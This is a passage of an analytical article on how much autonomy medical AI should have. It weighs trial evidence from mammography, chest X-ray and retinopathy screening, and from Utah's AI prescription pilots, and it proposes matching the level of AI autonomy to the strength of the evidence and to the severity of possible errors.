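Emanuel and colleagues cite Vaccaro and Goh's work, described earlier, and newer comparisons. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises two of the newer ones. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), an analysis of 52 clinical studies, also found that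 clinicians improved with AI but the pair rarely achieved the full benefit of combining their strengths.

Nearly all the evidence in the JAMA article comes from written cases and simulations, so it supports testing autonomous AI in a trial more than adopting it for general use. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where they accept that AI works best with a clinician because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians.

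Two of the four authors could profit if others accept their argument. Advisory Board (2026) identifies them as Neal Khosla, chief executive of Curai Health, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Their critics also have interests. John Whyte heads the American Medical Association, which represents physicians, and said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop".

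### Dividing the cases

AI and clinicians could also handle different work instead of checking each other. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, proposed three ways to do this in a 2025 editorial, which RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes:

- AI prepares the background from the patient's records, then the radiologist interprets the scan.
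- The radiologist interprets the scan, then AI drafts the report.
- AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest.

Only the last arrangement lets AI decide without review, and Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that it was the most promising. He and Topol consider complete automation no better supported than having AI assist with every case, so they don't go as far as Emanuel and colleagues.

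A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this kind of division of work on 31,301 screening mammograms. AI labelled 19,917 normal, and two radiologists read each of the other 11,384 with AI support, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The same exams also went through ordinary double reading for comparison.

Readings fell by 63.6%, and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 exams (abstract republished by the Institut National du Cancer, 2026). But radiologists called back 14.8% more women, so the recall rate did not meet the trial's standard for being no worse than with ordinary reading. These rates correspond to about 30 more cancers detected and 220 more recalls.

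The rise in detection must have come from the exams that radiologists read with AI support, because leaving the other 19,917 mammograms unread can't have raised it. The trial therefore shows that a hospital can let AI clear some exams alone, have radiologists read the rest with AI support, and still find more cancers overall. However, the rise in detection is not evidence that clearing exams this way was harmless.

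The time AI saves may also matter less than it seems. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, calculated the effect of using AI in place of one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. Halving the reading work would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they spend 30 to 60 seconds on each exam and have many other duties.

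### The cost of waiting

People who argue for caution usually compare AI with a competent clinician who has time for the patient. Many patients have no such clinician, and others receive a wrong diagnosis from theirs. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. Nobody knows how many of these errors AI would prevent, but delaying a tool that prevented even a small share would harm many people.

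The benefit of AI depends on what would happen without it. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people in a district have a treatable disease. The only specialist can see 500 people and recognises 90% of cases. She could use an AI test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity to choose whom to see.

| | Cases found without AI | Cases found with AI screening first |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist, 500 appointments | 23 | 133 |
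| Enough specialists to see everyone | 450 | 360 |

AI is valuable when there is only one specialist, because it fills her appointments with people who are more likely to be ill. The example assumes that without AI she would see people at random, which exaggerates the gain if the sickest already come to her. Where there are enough specialists, AI does harm by turning away 100 ill people whom a specialist would have examined. It could also harm those 100 people in the poorer district if a negative result stops them from seeking help when they get worse.

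Companies also cite the dangers of delayed care to promote their products. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, warns in a quote in Medical Economics (2026) that people whose blood pressure medicine has run out may miss doses during a three-week wait for a doctor, which puts them at risk of a stroke. That is a good argument for faster renewals, but it favors AI only if a nurse, pharmacist or online doctor could not renew prescriptions as quickly.

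### Does a human in the loop add safety or just take the blame?

A clinician can protect patients from AI errors only with enough time, information and authority to overrule the AI. Even then, rare errors are hard to catch. If one in 1,000 X-rays that AI labels normal is labelled wrongly, a doctor who checks 100 of them a day will encounter an error about once every ten working days, and could easily stop looking closely.

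The doctor may still be legally responsible for the missed disease, and Sánchez points out that a clinician could also face a claim for rejecting correct advice. He cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution has received its first negligence claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

Utah's pilots separate responsibility from review more openly. Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, even at stages when no physician reviews it beforehand, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This gives the patient someone to hold responsible, though it does not make the prescription safer. The state also requires the companies to carry malpractice insurance or self-insure, and forbids them from broadly disclaiming liability, so the physician does not bear all the risk.

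Hospitals can test whether their own reviewers improve safety by inserting cases with known AI errors into the normal workload, then counting how many errors the reviewers catch and how many correct results they overturn. If reviewers catch few errors, the hospital should change the review or stop presenting it as a safeguard.

### Autonomous systems in use

Screening for diabetic retinopathy was one of the first uses of AI without a doctor's review. Sánchez describes a 2018 trial of 900 people with diabetes in which a system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the system would find 87, miss 13 and wrongly refer 84 of the others.

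This screening task suits autonomous AI better than most. A positive result leads to an eye examination before any treatment, so a specialist can correct a false alarm. The disease usually develops slowly, so the next screening may catch a case that the system missed. Some patients would otherwise have no eye examination.

Clearing normal chest X-rays is riskier, because a missed lung cancer may grow before anyone takes another image. ChestLink, a program that signs off normal X-rays without a radiologist, received European certification in 2022, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of such systems and found a pooled sensitivity of 97.8%. They concluded that the technology is ready for clinical practice.

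Their counts from three of the studies show why a single accuracy figure is not enough.

| Study | X-rays | Share AI cleared | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal | Share of abnormal X-rays that AI cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 0.10% | 33.3% |
| Hospital patients, Denmark | 1,529 | 8.5% | 7.7% | 0.9% |

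In the Indian study, the system missed a third of all abnormal X-rays, yet only one in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. That rate was low because abnormalities were rare. Clearing every X-ray without looking at it would have been wrong only three times in 1,000. The Danish system missed very little, but it cleared few X-rays, so it would have saved radiologists little work.

An earlier British study, *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023), reports that AI cleared 20% of X-rays and made errors in 0.77%. The error rate is 36 errors as a share of all the X-rays, including those the AI left for radiologists. Among the X-rays it cleared, about 4% were abnormal. Radiologists who audited the errors considered none of them clinically significant, which is more reassuring than the low error rate.

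Vasilev and colleagues rely heavily on one large real-world study, which Vasilev also led. They list no false alarms among its 575,549 X-rays, which would mean that 45% of the people screened had an abnormality, but elsewhere they put the usual share at 1% to 20%. They may have counted as abnormal every X-ray that the AI did not clear, which would inflate both sensitivity and specificity. If 1% to 20% were abnormal, the study's 290 missed cases would imply a sensitivity of 95.0% to 99.7%, instead of the 99.9% in the review. The system may still be good, but the evidence is weaker than the review suggests.

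Using AI to rule out cancer in harmless-looking skin lesions is harder to test, because doctors rarely biopsy them. Researchers would need to follow the patients long enough for a missed melanoma to become apparent.

### Utah's pilots

Utah lets companies test AI that state rules would otherwise block. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the state waived its requirements and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic's pilot covers renewals of about 190 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. A physician approves every renewal in the first phase, but in later phases only a sample is reviewed.

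Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company also reports a figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician reviewed only cases the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate.

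The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more cases. That would make the service more convenient, but the company would need to check that the adjusted system still refers patients who need a doctor.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started and asked the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs. The state kept the pilot running, noting that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and later set up a working group with the board. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence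 of benefit.

A newer pilot goes further by letting AI diagnose a condition and start treatment. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health's app prescribes creams and other topical treatments to adults with mild acne. It can't prescribe pills, and it must block or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, physicians check only a weekly sample. The Office of AI Policy describes a different schedule, in which two physicians approve each early prescription, weekly reviews follow, and monthly audits then cover at least 10% of cases. It also requires the AI to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time before physician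 oversight is first reduced.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). If the clinicians saw each recommendation before making up their minds, automation bias could explain some of that agreement. The figure also doesn't show whether patients' skin improved.

The early stages include too few patients to rule out rare harm. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, using a 95% confidence limit. After 500 patients with no serious errors, it could still be as high as 0.6%, which may be acceptable for an acne cream but not for a heart drug.

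Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous. The pilots are designed to reduce review in stages, so they should be judged on whether the evidence at each stage justifies the next reduction.

### Matching autonomy to evidence

The Office of AI Policy requires more evidence when a wrong answer would cause greater harm or be harder to undo. The cost of delay adds a third consideration, the care patients would receive without the AI. The table applies these considerations to four levels of autonomy.

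| Level of autonomy | Evidence needed if errors are mild and reversible and other care is scarce | Evidence needed if errors are severe or permanent and other care is good |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises, clinician decides | Accuracy on local patients | A trial of clinicians with and without AI, including cases where the AI is wrong |
| AI decides, clinician approves each case | Agreement with clinicians who have not seen the AI's answer | Tests with planted errors showing that reviewers catch them |
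| AI acts, clinician reviews every case afterwards | Hundreds of approved cases without a serious error | Proof that reviewers can correct an error before it causes harm |
| AI acts, clinician checks samples | Follow-up showing that patients do as well as with ordinary care | Large randomised trials with results for each main patient group, then monitoring for rare harms |

Mild acne belongs in the middle column. A wrong prescription will usually irritate the skin or fail to work, and the patient can stop using it. The alternative may be a long wait for an appointment. So it is reasonable to review prescriptions afterwards once several hundred cases have gone well. Before relying on samples, Nolla should follow up with its patients to find out whether their acne improved and whether any had a different condition.

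Deciding whether to send home an emergency patient with chest pain belongs in the right-hand column. A missed heart attack can kill within hours, so reviewing the decision the next day may be too late. The patient is also already in a hospital with doctors, heart tracings and blood tests. To show with 95% confidence that AI would wrongly send home fewer than one in 1,000 such patients, researchers would need to follow about 3,000 whom it had judged safe to leave and find no missed heart attacks. They would then need a randomised trial to show that patients did at least as well when AI made the decision as when a doctor did. AI should only advise the doctor until both studies have shown these results.

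The answer could be different for the same chest pain in a remote clinic without a doctor. If the nurse would otherwise have to guess which patients to send to a distant hospital, letting AI decide could be justified on less evidence, as long as it sent doubtful cases to the hospital.
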